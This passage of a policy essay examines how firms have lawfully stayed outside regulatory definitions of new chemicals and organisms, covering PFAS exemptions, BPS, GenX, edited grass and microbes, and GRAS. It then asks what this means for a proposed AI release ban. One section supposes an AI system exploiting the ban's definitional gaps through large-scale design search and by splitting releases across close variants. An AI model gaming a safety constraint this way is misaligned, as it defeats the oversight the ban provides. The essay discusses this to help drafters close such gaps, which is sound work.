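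The case also shows why checking only what a plant is supposed to make is not enough. Polyethylene, fluorine and plastic drums are all familiar, so a verifier that checked only the ingredients and the declared product would have passed them. Someone had to test the contents of a container to find the PFAS.

### Limits on quantity, place and use

If identity alone is not enough, a release ban needs a condition with three parts. It would permit a release only if the substance or organism is in the baseline, the record includes that use of it in that place, and the total quantity released there stays within a limit. The table shows which part would catch some of the cases above.

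| Release | Result if the ban checks identity alone | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Cane toads in Queensland, 1935 | Permitted | Place |
| The influenza virus of 1977 | Permitted | List of known dangers |
| CFCs, under a baseline from 1970 | Permitted | Quantity |
| PFOA from fluorinated containers | Permitted | Use, if someone tests for by-products |

The quantity limit has to apply to everyone's releases combined. Suppose the factories in a region release 100 tonnes of a solvent a year, and the ban lets each AI-run plant release 10 tonnes because that is normal for one plant. Thirty such plants would add 300 tonnes and quadruple the total, even though each had complied. The plants' verifiers would need a shared record of how much each plant had released.

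An annual limit also means very different things for different chemicals. If a region releases R tonnes a year of a substance with a half-life of h years, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at about

R × h ÷ 0.69

If 100 tonnes are released each year, the accumulated amount levels off at less than 3 tonnes for a chemical with a half-life of a week, but at about 7,200 tonnes for one with a half-life of 50 years. Drafters who wanted to limit the accumulated amount would have to know how quickly each substance breaks down, so the ban would need part of the world model it was meant to avoid.

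They could avoid some of this work by setting every limit at the current level of releases, without asking whether that level is safe, but the records are patchy. EPA collects production volumes and broad categories of use every four years, but generally only from sites that make or import more than about 11 tonnes of a chemical a year. Limits set this way would also allow existing harm to continue. An AI system that took over Inhance's plants could keep making the same number of the same containers, with PFOA as a by-product, unless PFOA were on the list of known dangers.

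## How firms have stayed outside the definitions

Inhance had been fluorinating containers for decades before EPA told it that a rule on new uses applied. Other firms knew the limits of a definition and planned around them. Most broke no rule, because they used an exemption as written or chose a substance or technique that the law did not cover. In some cases critics disputed the firm's reading of the law, and in one case EPA alleged a breach. The difference between breaking a rule and avoiding it matters for a release ban, because a verifier can stop a machine from breaking a rule but will approve anything the rule allows.

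### Small quantities

TSCA lets EPA excuse a new chemical from the usual notice if the agency determines that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk". EPA used this power in 1985 to create a low-volume exemption. The exemption now allows a company to make about 10,000 kilograms of an exempted chemical a year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. EPA has 30 days to review an application instead of 90, and it cannot order tests as it can after a full review. Until January 2025, a company could start production if the 30 days passed without an answer.

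The exemption makes sense for speciality chemicals. A semiconductor factory may need only a few hundred kilograms of a light-sensitive compound each year, and a long review could cost the maker more than it earns from the sales.

Companies also used the exemption for PFAS, the persistent fluorinated chemicals that include PFOA. About 600 PFAS had exemptions by July 2021, according to EPA (2021). The agency told EWG, a campaign group, that it had granted roughly 490 exemptions since 2000 and about 80 for long-chain compounds, mostly before then. Earthjustice's *EPA’s Newly Announced Plan to Rein in PFAS is Lacking* claims that more PFAS reached the market through exemptions and similar routes than through full review.

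All of this was lawful. At 10 tonnes each, 600 exemptions would allow up to 6,000 tonnes a year, though actual production is probably much lower. An annual limit also works poorly for PFAS because they accumulate from year to year. EWG reports contamination from exempted PFAS across New Jersey and in ski waxes.

EPA first asked companies to withdraw 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS, and after 2016 they gave up more than half of them. In April 2021 the agency announced that it would probably refuse new exemption applications for PFAS. It then reviewed eight and found them all ineligible. EPA (2024) made the policy binding. Since 17 January 2025, the agency has had to deny any low-volume exemption application for a PFAS without examining its merits, and the company must file a full premanufacture notice instead.

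Industry commenters objected that PFAS are too varied to treat as one class and that EPA had no evidence that all of them pose a risk. EPA agreed that they vary and said it had made no finding about their risk, but argued that it knew too little about most PFAS to clear them within 30 days. This is a good reason for a longer review but a weak one for a permanent ban.

For this rule, EPA defined PFAS by three structural patterns. The most common requires two neighbouring carbon atoms that both carry fluorine. The agency left out compounds with a single fluorinated carbon because it expects them to break down more easily. Trifluoroacetic acid has only one such carbon, yet it is extremely persistent. It counts as a PFAS under the broader definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but not under EPA's. A company that wants the exemption could therefore look for a compound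 just outside the three patterns.

The rule also covers chemicals that are likely to turn into PFAS in the body or the environment, or to contain them as impurities. This closes a gap, but applying it requires predicting what a chemical will turn into.

Companies still hold more than 600 of the older exemptions and have withdrawn 58, according to EPA's *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program*, updated in September 2026. The latest withdrawal listed dates from March 2024. EPA may revoke the remaining exemptions case by case, but has said it will consider the effects on semiconductor makers, electric vehicles and defence.

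The 2024 rule has survived its first court challenge. National Law Review's *No Ban, No Problem* reports that on 26 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied all the petitions against the part of the rule on persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals. Environmental groups wanted EPA to bar those chemicals from the exemptions, as it had barred PFAS, but the court held that EPA could decide case by case. Congress could still change the exemption. According to Mondaq, a Senate discussion draft from February 2026 would write a modified version into TSCA, but by June nobody had introduced the draft as a bill.

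Making a chemical under a low-volume exemption does not add it to the TSCA Inventory, but another company may get the same chemical listed by taking it through full review. The chemical is then no longer new, and the exemption's limits stop binding the company that holds it. By February 2024, more than 460 exemptions, including some for low releases and exposures, covered chemicals that had since joined the Inventory. About 125 of those chemicals were in the confidential part, so some holders may not have known that their limits had lapsed.

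### Polymers and the European tonne

Because REACH's one-tonne threshold applies to each company separately, ten importers could each lawfully bring in 900 kilograms of the same new substance without anyone registering it. The threshold spares small firms the cost of a dossier, and without it a laboratory supplier with thousands of products would have to register every one.

TSCA and REACH also make exceptions for polymers. The usual reason is that very large molecules do not easily pass through skin, lungs or gut. Under one version of the TSCA exemption, a polymer must have an average molecular weight of at least 1,000, with limits on the share of smaller molecules. The manufacturer decides for itself whether its polymer qualifies and need not notify EPA before starting production.

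A polymer's size is a poor guide to its safety if the polymer can break apart. Some polymers have fluorinated side chains that can come loose and form smaller, persistent PFAS. In 2010 EPA removed many of these polymers from the exemption because it could no longer conclude that they posed no unreasonable risk. Manufacturing can cause harm even if the finished polymer is inert, because companies often make fluoropolymers with fluorinated processing aids, some of which escape.

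REACH goes further and exempts all polymers from registration. A company can sell a new polymer in any quantity without registering it, although companies must generally register the monomers. In 2020, the European Commission promised a revision of REACH that would have required registration of some polymers. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025.

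On 27 April 2026 the Commission dropped the revision. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) reports that Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that reopening the law would not help when industry needed certainty and predictability. The German chemical industry association agreed, arguing that the EU already had some of the strictest chemical rules in the world. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. The count suggests that industry had more access, but does not show that its argument was wrong.

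The Commission still plans to amend REACH's annexes through a committee procedure. It could use that procedure to require more data on substances made in small quantities, but it no longer appears to be considering polymer registration.

### A listed relative

A company can avoid rules on both new and restricted chemicals by using an existing, unrestricted chemical. The best-known example is bisphenol S (BPS), which manufacturers used to replace bisphenol A (BPA).

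BPA was a common ingredient in the coating on till receipts, where heat makes it react with a dye to form the print. It can mimic oestrogen. Appleton Papers, a large American producer of receipt paper, switched to BPS in 2006. The two molecules are very similar. Both have two phenol rings, but a different group joins the rings in each. BPS was already on the TSCA Inventory, so the switch needed no premanufacture notice.

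The company had reason to think BPS was an improvement, because early tests suggested that it had weaker hormonal effects than BPA. But in 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed the available studies and concluded that BPS was about as hormonally active as BPA. EPA had meanwhile compared 19 possible replacements for BPA in receipts and found none that was clearly safer.

The same thing happened in Europe on a larger scale. The EU restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020, and the use of BPS in such paper roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019 as producers prepared. In 2023 the European Chemicals Agency added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern. The EU's later ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other bisphenols that the EU has officially classified as hazardous in certain ways, so it covers BPS but not a similar chemical that nobody has tested. Germany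 proposed a restriction on a wider group of bisphenols in 2022, but withdrew the proposal the next year to revise it.

Restricting a whole group of related chemicals would stop most such substitutions, but it would also block any safe chemicals in the group. A release ban based on the Inventory would have allowed the switch to BPS.

### GenX, as a product and as a byproduct

GenX is a different case because its maker, DuPont, did submit it for review. DuPont wanted a replacement for PFOA, which it used as a processing aid to make fluoropolymers. GenX has a shorter fluorinated chain than PFOA, and scientists expected it to build up less in the body.

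In 2008 DuPont filed premanufacture notices for two related substances, and EPA responded with an order in 2009. The order's main condition, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Investigation At US EPA Probes Oversight Of GenX Manufacture*, was that DuPont and its American customers capture 99 per cent of the chemicals' releases to air and water, then destroy or recycle them. The order passed to Chemours when DuPont transferred the business to it in 2015.

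The order did not apply to GenX that arose as a byproduct of making something else, according to the John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank. DuPont's plant near Fayetteville had been releasing byproduct GenX into the Cape Fear River since as early as 1980, nearly thirty years before the company made it commercially. Whether the order covered GenX leaving the plant could therefore depend on which production line it came from.

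Under TSCA's general rules, too, a company usually does not have to file a premanufacture notice for a byproduct that it has no separate commercial purpose for making. Almost every chemical reaction produces some unwanted compounds, and a separate notice for each one would overwhelm companies and EPA. A company that files a notice for a new chemical must describe the byproducts it knows about, but a company that uses an old process to make an old product may never have to file one. Earthjustice objects that, as a result, PFAS byproducts get no safety review.

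Companies may also have to report less about byproducts than EPA originally planned. In November 2025 the agency proposed to exempt byproducts and impurities from a rule that requires companies to report once on the PFAS they made or imported between 2011 and 2022. According to National Law Review's *EPA Postpones Start of Reporting Period* (2026), EPA later delayed the start of reporting until as late as January 2027, partly to consider thousands of comments on the proposal.

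Residents downstream learned from a local newspaper in June 2017 that GenX was in their drinking water. EPA inspected the Fayetteville plant and another in West Virginia that year, eight years after the order. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2020) later investigated what the agency had done to check that the companies were complying.

In 2019 EPA alleged that Chemours had also broken rules that did apply to it. According to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *EPA Citation to Chemours Shows Enforcement Push Under TSCA*, the agency claimed that the company had not kept GenX production in an enclosed process or controlled releases as the 2009 order required. EPA also found that Chemours's West Virginia plant exceeded its water permit's limits for PFOA and GenX on various dates between 2018 and 2023.

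North Carolina's environment department imposed much tighter controls. NCDEQ's *Chemours Consent Order* describes a 99.9 per cent reduction in GenX air emissions across the Fayetteville site. Chemours also had to install an oxidiser to burn waste gases and destroy 99.99 per cent of the PFAS in them. That would leave 100 grams of each tonne of PFAS entering it, compared with 10 kilograms under a 99 per cent standard. Unlike the federal order, the state's controls also covered PFAS that the plant produced as byproducts.

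Chemours denied any violation in the state case. In June 2026 it agreed to a $450 million federal settlement over alleged violations of TSCA and of water and waste laws at four plants. The settlement still needed court approval when the company announced it, and Chemours (2026) states that the agreement is not an admission of fault.

The GenX case weakens the argument that review solves the problems of a simple definition. EPA correctly identified GenX as new, reviewed it and imposed conditions, but a source that the review did not cover had already polluted the river. As with Inhance's containers, a verifier that checked only the intended product would have missed the pollution.

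### Grass without pest DNA

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has regulated genetically engineered plants since 1987 under laws against plant pests. Its original rule covered an engineered plant mainly if the plant, the source of its added DNA or the organism used to deliver that DNA was on a list of plant pests. In the early years the rule covered almost every engineered crop, because developers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, and controlled them with DNA from a plant virus.

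Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, had already spent years seeking approval under the rule for a bentgrass that tolerated the herbicide glyphosate. The bentgrass contained DNA from listed pests, and it had spread from field trials in Oregon. For its next product, a glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, Scotts took all the added DNA from other plants and inserted it with a gene gun, which shoots tiny DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells.

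Scotts asked USDA whether the bluegrass came under the rule, and in July 2011 the department replied that it did not. The company's use of the definition was lawful and its reasoning was sound, since the rule existed to control plant pests and nothing in the grass or its production came from one. Critics replied that the source of the DNA had nothing to do with the risk. Kentucky bluegrass is a perennial that spreads readily and pollinates by wind, so the tolerance could reach wild grass and organic pastures. USDA separately considered regulating the plant as a noxious weed and decided against it, but Tom Vilsack, the agriculture secretary, asked Scotts to work with growers who wanted to keep their fields free of the grass.

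Dozens of developers later asked USDA similar questions. Many had used gene editing, which can leave no foreign DNA in the plant. In 2020 USDA rewrote the rule to cover engineered plants whatever the source of their DNA, unless they were exempt. A plant was exempt if it had a single change that conventional breeding could have produced, such as a deletion of any size, a change to one DNA letter or the addition of a gene from the plant's own gene pool. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plant was exempt, and could ask USDA to confirm it.

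The rewritten rule lasted four years. Farming and environmental groups sued, arguing among other things that its exemptions were too generous. In December 2024 a federal court in California held that USDA had not adequately justified the exemptions and annulled the whole rule, including the part that would have covered Scotts' bluegrass. The 1987 rule came back into force, with the gap that Scotts had used.

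### Microbes edited within one genus

Pivot Bio, an American company, sells bacteria that live on the roots of maize and supply it with nitrogen. The wild strains can take nitrogen from the air, but they largely stop in fertilised soil, which already contains plenty. For its first product, the company deleted a gene that helps switch the process off and replaced it with another of the bacterium's own DNA sequences, which acts as a new switch. The edited bacteria keep producing nitrogen compounds even in fertilised soil.

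TSCA treats a microbe as new only if it combines DNA from different genera. All the DNA in Pivot Bio's microbe comes from the same genus, so the company does not have to notify EPA. Farmers have used its products on millions of acres.

The company also has an environmental case. Making synthetic fertiliser uses a great deal of fossil fuel, and nitrogen that crops do not absorb can pollute water or turn into nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. If the bacteria replace some of that fertiliser, keeping them off the market also harms the environment. Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, argues that living microbes can multiply, exchange genes with others and spread beyond the field, and that nobody can recall them afterwards.

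There is no evidence that Pivot Bio's bacteria have caused harm. But they now do something in fertilised soil that their wild relatives largely do not. This difference does not affect the result of the test, which depends only on where the DNA came from. EPA has not changed the test.

### Firms that certify themselves

American food law lets companies judge for themselves whether a substance falls under the main exception to its definition of a food additive. Under a 1958 statute, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it uses a new food additive. But a substance does not legally count as a food additive if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use, a category known as GRAS. Salt and vinegar qualify because they were commonly used in food long before 1958, while newer ingredients need generally available scientific evidence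 of their safety.

A company may decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS. It may, but need not, send FDA a notice explaining its reasons. If FDA raises doubts, the company can ask it to stop evaluating the notice, and may still sell the ingredient if the company remains convinced that it qualifies.

Nobody knows how many ingredients reached the market without a notice. In 2011 Thomas Neltner and colleagues estimated that companies had made about 1,000 safety decisions without telling FDA. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to have entered the market this way. The second figure is lower partly because it includes only chemicals with some public trace.

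Even when companies did send notices, the safety decisions were made by people they or their consultants had chosen. Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices from 1997 to 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the decision in about 22 per cent of them, an employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer in 13 per cent, and a panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant in the rest.

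Companies reply that they remain legally responsible for unsafe food and that a formal petition can take years. They also need scientific support that other experts can examine, so their private decisions are not necessarily arbitrary. The system probably saves time without much risk when a new ingredient is a minor variation on a well-studied one.

Letting companies decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) works much less well when the ingredient is unfamiliar. In 2022 Daily Harvest, a meal-delivery company, sold a lentil dish containing flour from the seeds of tara, a South American tree. FDA received reports of 393 illnesses and 133 hospital admissions among people who had eaten it. In 2024 the agency concluded that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS in food and was therefore an unapproved additive, which made its use unlawful. Nobody outside the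 companies had checked whether the flour met the definition.

Campaigners had already tried to end the voluntary system in court, but a federal judge upheld it in 2021. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed FDA to explore ending firms' option to decide in private that an ingredient is GRAS. That September the government's regulatory agenda listed October as the target for proposing a rule to make notices compulsory, but FDA proposed nothing that month. Only a final rule or an act of Congress can make notices compulsory. A rule would probably face a legal challenge, because the statute excludes GRAS ingredients from the definition of a food additive and does not mention notices.

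### Repairs and a more thorough search

The table sets out the cases by the part of the definition they turned on.

| Element | Case | Legal position | Regulator's repair | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | PFAS under the low-volume exemption | Lawful | EPA barred new PFAS exemptions from 2025 | Yes, but more than 600 old ones remain |
| Quantity | Imports below one tonne under REACH | Lawful | None | – |
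| Class | Fluorinated polymers under TSCA | Lawful | EPA narrowed the exemption in 2010 | Yes |
| Class | Polymers under REACH | Lawful | The Commission planned to require registration | No, it dropped the plan in 2026 |
| Identity | BPS in place of BPA | Lawful | The EU listed BPS in 2023 and restricted some uses | Yes for BPS, but not for untested relatives |
| Identity and purpose | GenX | Byproduct outside the 2009 order; EPA also alleged breaches | State controls and a federal settlement | State controls cut releases; the settlement needed court approval |
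| Technique | Scotts' bluegrass | Lawful | USDA rewrote its rule in 2020 | No, a court annulled it in 2024 |
| Technique | Pivot Bio's microbes | Lawful | None | – |
| Self-assessment | GRAS ingredients without notice | Lawful if the company is right | FDA began work on compulsory notices in 2025 | Depends on a final rule |

The fixes that lasted were narrow, with EPA removing a group of chemicals from an exemption it had created itself. Broader fixes needed legislators' agreement or had to survive in court, and they often failed. Most fixes were also slow. For example, EPA had been granting low-volume exemptions for PFAS since the 1980s and did not bar new ones until 2025.

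Most of these firms wanted to avoid cost and delay, not to release something dangerous, and the definitions made some products cheaper to sell than others. A release ban would create the same incentive for an AI system that designs products. If the ban rules out most of its designs, a system that optimises for permitted ones will concentrate on products the definition leaves out, even if nobody has told it to look for loopholes.

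An AI system would differ from a firm in how many designs it could try. Suppose a definition blocks 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous designs. If a firm develops ten dangerous designs without realising they are dangerous, the chance that at least one passes is about 1 per cent. If an AI system proposes 10,000, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. These figures assume that each design passes or fails independently, but a system that learned from earlier rejections could do better.

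A thorough search could also let an AI system get around limits that work reasonably well against firms. The low-volume exemption applies to each chemical separately. A manufacturer that needs 100 tonnes a year of a new coating ingredient would rarely pay to develop ten different ones to stay within the 10-tonne limit. An AI system might design ten close relatives that do the same job at little extra cost, and each would qualify on volume. Drafters could prevent this by setting a single limit on all of a system's exempt releases instead of one for each substance. They could also restrict how many designs it may submit, although that would slow useful work too.

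Drafters could use the same kind of search before the ban takes effect, by asking an AI system to find harmful things that the definition would allow. This would probably reveal many gaps with less harm than waiting for a polluted river or an outbreak of illness to expose them. Even if the search found nothing, the definition might still be unsafe, because a more capable system might later find gaps that the first one missed.

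## Which parts of the definitions a machine could check

An AI system can search a definition for gaps only if drafters write it in a form a computer can run. Some legal phrases are easy to write that way, but others depend on facts that nobody can learn by examining the thing itself. The table sorts phrases from the laws above by what determines whether they apply.

"Structure or sequence" means the program needs only the thing itself and, for an edited plant, its parent. "Database" means it also needs a complete record to compare the thing with. "History or society" covers what people did, ate, believed or intended. A counterfactual concerns what could or would happen, such as the result of a cross that no breeder has tried.

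| Law | Phrase or rule | What decides it | Main obstacle for a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA | "particular molecular identity" | Structure | A UVCB has no single structure |
| EU rules on edited plants | Insertions of up to 20 nucleotides | Sequence | Neighbouring changes can be counted in two ways |
| TSCA | "not included in the chemical substance list" | Database | Part of the list is confidential |
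| Cartagena Protocol | "novel combination of genetic material" | Database | Most natural genomes are unknown |
| EPA's rules on microorganisms | "intergeneric" | Database | Taxonomists move species between genera |
| Novel Food Regulation | Consumption "to a significant degree" before 15 May 1997 | History | Records are patchy, and the law gives no number |
| New Zealand's 1996 Act | Species present before 29 July 1998 | History | Nobody surveyed every species |
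| TSCA | "significant new use" | History | EPA has no full record of old uses |
| US food law | "generally recognized as safe" | Society | It depends on what experts believe |
| EU rules on edited plants | No intended herbicide tolerance | Society | It depends on the developer's purpose |
| Cartagena Protocol | The technique overcomes natural barriers | Counterfactual | Someone must know what could have crossed without it |
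| EU rules on edited plants | "gene pool for conventional breeding purposes" | Counterfactual | It includes crosses that nobody has made |
| TSCA exemptions | "will not present an unreasonable risk" | Counterfactual | Someone must predict the effects of release |

Making a phrase easier to compute usually changes its meaning. The EU replaced "could arise by breeding" with numerical limits that a program can check, but counting DNA letters does not establish what breeders could do. Food officials record findings about a food's history in a database, the Novel Food Catalogue, but it covers only foods that someone has asked about.

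A program does not always need to check every condition. An organism counts as an LMO under the Cartagena Protocol only if it meets all three conditions, so showing that one fails is enough to exclude it. For example, a program might be able to prove from a laboratory's equipment log that the lab used only selection. If a release ban copied the Protocol's definition, this easy proof would exempt the organism from the ban. Proving that the ban covers an organism would require showing that it meets all three conditions.

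### Rules about families of chemicals

The easiest definitions to automate describe a piece of molecular structure. *Reconciling Terminology of the Universe of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*, the OECD's 2021 report, defines PFAS this way. With a few exceptions, a chemical is a PFAS if it contains at least one saturated carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. A program can check a molecule's carbon atoms one by one and stop at the first match. The antidepressant fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, qualifies because it has a carbon with three fluorines.

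*Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in PubChem* (Schymanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that over 7 million of the 116 million compounds in PubChem, a public database, met the OECD definition of PFAS, or about 6 per cent. Earlier lists of PFAS were smaller by several orders of magnitude, and *Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs* (2025) estimates that companies have made and used only several thousand. A rule based on chemical structure can therefore cover a chemical before anyone makes it, which is useful for a list of known dangers, but it can't show whether the chemical is already in commerce.

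Regulators can also disagree about which structure to look for. EPA's narrower definition, quoted in a 2021 letter of objection from EWG, requires two neighbouring fluorinated carbons, so it does not cover fluoxetine. The signatories of the 2025 statement called the OECD definition "unambiguous" and feared that IUPAC, which sets standards for chemical names, would endorse a narrower one for political or economic reasons. Software can apply either definition exactly, but the choice between them depends on what the regulator wants to control.

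The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses structural families. Its schedules list some chemicals individually and describe others as a fixed molecular scaffold with groups that can vary. One family covers more than two million chemicals. The Australia Group, a forum of governments that coordinates export controls, instead lists 89 precursors individually, because customs officers are rarely chemists and could not tell whether a chemical belongs to a family.

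*Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) describes a prototype that does this work for the officer. The officer enters a name, a CAS number or a structural identifier. The software converts it into a structure, standardises that structure so that variants of the same chemical match, and compares it with the individual chemicals and the families. This takes seconds. The prototype covers eight control lists, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept*. American University has since released a free web application by Costanzi that does the same with new software.

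The comparison itself works well, but the prototype could not convert some names and CAS numbers into structures. For one isotopically labelled chemical, which contains a heavier or lighter form of one of its atoms, it failed with both the name and the number but succeeded with the structural identifier. These failures matter more for a list of dangers than for a list of permitted things. If a tool only looks for dangerous matches, it will find none for a chemical it cannot convert, and the chemical may pass.

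The treaty's scientific advisers recommend that the entry for a scheduled chemical also cover its isotopically labelled versions and stereoisomers. A release ban could group chemicals just as broadly in its list of dangers, but its baseline should still treat a new stereoisomer as a different chemical.

### Law as code

Programmers have been turning whole statutes into code since the 1980s. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated much of a 1981 citizenship law into Prolog, a language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. For example, a person is a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and a parent was a citizen or settled there. The program replaces each legal concept with its definition until only undefined facts remain, which the user supplies.

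The team had to revise the program's rules as it worked through the Act. The first version treated being a parent as a fixed relationship. But under later sections, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate when the parents later married, so the program had to record who was a parent on which date.

The program left vague phrases such as "good character" for the user to decide, giving qualified answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". It also made the closed-world assumption, which COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, summarises as "unknown = false". Sergot and colleagues thought this acceptable where a law lists every case in which something holds. An inventory does that, but the surviving records of what Europeans ate before 1997 are incomplete.

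Newer languages follow the structure of statutes more closely. In Catala, which Denis Merigoux and colleagues introduced in 2021, a programmer writes a general rule and then the exceptions that override it. Bae (2026) recounts in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that a Catala version of the French rules on family benefits matched the official calculator and revealed that another project had left out a rule.

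Language models can now write such code, but code that runs may still be wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala for French tax law 88.8 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the code stated the law correctly. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a check, written by a model from January 2024, that returned true whatever the facts were. If the code for a release ban had that fault, it would approve every release without giving an error message.

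The best recent results come from tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate American tax forms and their instructions into programs, then tested the programs on returns that accountants had prepared separately. GPT-6's first attempt got 95 per cent of the returns completely right, and repair against a different set of worked examples raised this to 100 per cent. The same repair method raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 52.5 to 85 per cent, though a simpler debugging method raised it to 95 per cent. But tax officials had already done much of the legal interpretation when they wrote the forms.

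Without that help, accuracy falls. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 against 95 decision models that the Dutch government uses to tell people whether they need an environmental permit. GPT-5.1 wrote its own versions from the legal text, and on average they agreed with the official ones in only 51 to 53 per cent of test scenarios. Newer language models would probably do better, but the gap in accuracy between forms and statutes is large.

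Models also disagree with one another. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, gave nine models the text of ten EU provisions, asked each for a tree of conditions, and used a logic solver to find every case on which two trees gave different answers. About half of the 304 comparable pairs disagreed on at least one case. Some disagreements were mistakes, such as requiring two conditions when either was enough. Others reflected real legal disputes. Four models answered yes and four answered no on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a certain police system that classifies people by race, and human commentators are divided over the same clause.

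Bae compared a hand-written program's answers with companies' own reports of whether they qualified for the benefits South Korean law gives to small and medium-sized firms. Listed companies report this each year. Across 10,901 reports, the program agreed with the companies 83 to 86 per cent of the time. Adding one transitional clause, which let some firms keep their old status until March 2018, raised agreement to between 89 and 90 per cent. Grandfathering clauses in a release ban would be similar transitional rules, so drafters should expect many of the errors there. The ban would also start without past decisions or worked examples to test a program against.

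### Open texture and a default answer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason why better programming cannot remove every doubt. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words in rules have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about an electric toy car. If they didn't, somebody still has to choose between a quiet park and the child's enjoyment when a child brings one.

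The history of novel-food law fits this account. The legislators who wrote the 1997 rules included ingredients isolated from animals but left unclear whether the rules covered a whole insect, such as a cricket. AI systems would produce many more cases that nobody had considered when the definitions were written.

A release ban can treat every doubtful case as "new", which most laws cannot do. Its drafters therefore need only a set of things that a program can prove to be old, rather than an exact boundary for newness. The ban covers everything else. For example, if eight programs split evenly over whether a borderline organism is new, the organism is not released.

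Hart warned that fixing a word's meaning in advance decides future cases before anyone knows what is at stake in them. A ban on vehicles in a park does little damage if it also keeps out toy cars, but applying the same approach to chemicals and organisms could stop a great deal of ordinary activity.

The default also leaves open what counts as a release. Pollen may escape from an AI-run greenhouse whenever a worker opens the door, and a farmer may sow seed because an AI system advised it. Drafters could count both as releases by the system, but then the ban would cover much of what people do on its advice.

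### A predicate that treats doubt as new

The schema used so far makes a thing old if it is the same as something in the baseline B under the identity rule S. A stricter version makes it old only if the verifier can prove this:

New(x) ⇔ there is no b in B such that K ⊢ S(x, b)

Permit(r) ⇔ for every x in Out(r): not New(x), and K ⊢ (x is not in D)

K is the evidence that the verifier accepts, such as DNA sequences, chemical analyses and production records. "K ⊢" means that the verifier can use K to prove the statement after the symbol. Out(r) is everything that a release r puts into the world, including by-products, and D is the list of known dangers. There are no exemptions yet. Limits on place, use and quantity would be further conditions of the same form.

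In this version, losing a record can block a release but never permit one, because the verifier can prove less without it. A chemical whose name the software cannot read stays inside, because the verifier can prove neither that it is old nor that it is absent from D. Any part of a sample that the laboratory cannot identify should be counted as an item in Out(r), which makes it new. False evidence is still a danger, because a forged record in K can prove that something new is old.

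### Testing the predicate on a seed crop

Suppose an AI-run farm is about to sow a rice variety that people have grown for decades. The baseline contains the variety's full DNA sequence, and S requires an exact match.

If rice mutates at the same rate as thale cress, about seven in a billion per DNA letter per generation, the expected number of new changes in a plant with two copies of a 400-million-letter genome is

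2 × 400,000,000 × (7 × 10⁻⁹) = 5.6

The chance that a plant has no new changes is e to the power −5.6, or about one in 270. So more than 99 per cent of the seeds would count as new, even though no one had altered them. Bread wheat, with about 16 billion DNA letters per copy of its genome, would average more than 200 new changes per plant. The farm could sow almost none of its seeds, and it would have to sequence every one to find those it could use.

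The drafters could allow up to 20 changed DNA letters. Only about one rice plant in two million would exceed that in a single generation, but changes accumulate, and a self-pollinating line would pass 20 on average after about six generations. If the drafters reset the baseline each year to avoid this, the crop could eventually differ from the original by any number of letters, as long as it changed by no more than 20 each year.

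A system that edits plants could also use all 20 letters of the tolerance for changes it had designed, so the ban would need to distinguish the changes the system made from ordinary mutation. The verifier could check the laboratory's records and allow the tolerance only for seed that no editing tool, mutagen or synthetic DNA had touched.

Even then, the system could search for a plant that already has a particular mutation instead of making the mutation itself. At the rate above, a particular single-letter change arises in about one rice plant in 214 million. A billion grains of rice weigh about 25 tonnes, and about five of them would carry the change. A system that could screen them all cheaply could find one and multiply it without editing a plant. Drafters could count selection as one of the system's own acts, but farming always involves some selection. For example, a robot that discards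 weak seedlings changes which genes reach the next generation.

### Testing it on burning wood

An AI-run heating plant that burns logs has a different problem, because no laboratory could identify everything in wood smoke. The smoke contains hundreds of compounds, and the mixture changes with the species of tree, the moisture in the wood and the temperature of the fire. Under the predicate, the unidentified part is new, so the plant is not allowed to light its boiler. TSCA avoids this problem because EPA's rules exempt substances that form when someone uses a fuel.

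One solution is to list "smoke from untreated wood burned in an ordinary boiler" as a single item, much as regulators name a UVCB by its source and process. The verifier would then need proof that the wood was untreated and the boiler ordinary. Another solution is to ignore unidentified compounds below some share of the output, say 0.1 per cent by weight. That still permits up to one kilogram in every tonne, and some combustion products, such as dioxins, are harmful in far smaller amounts.

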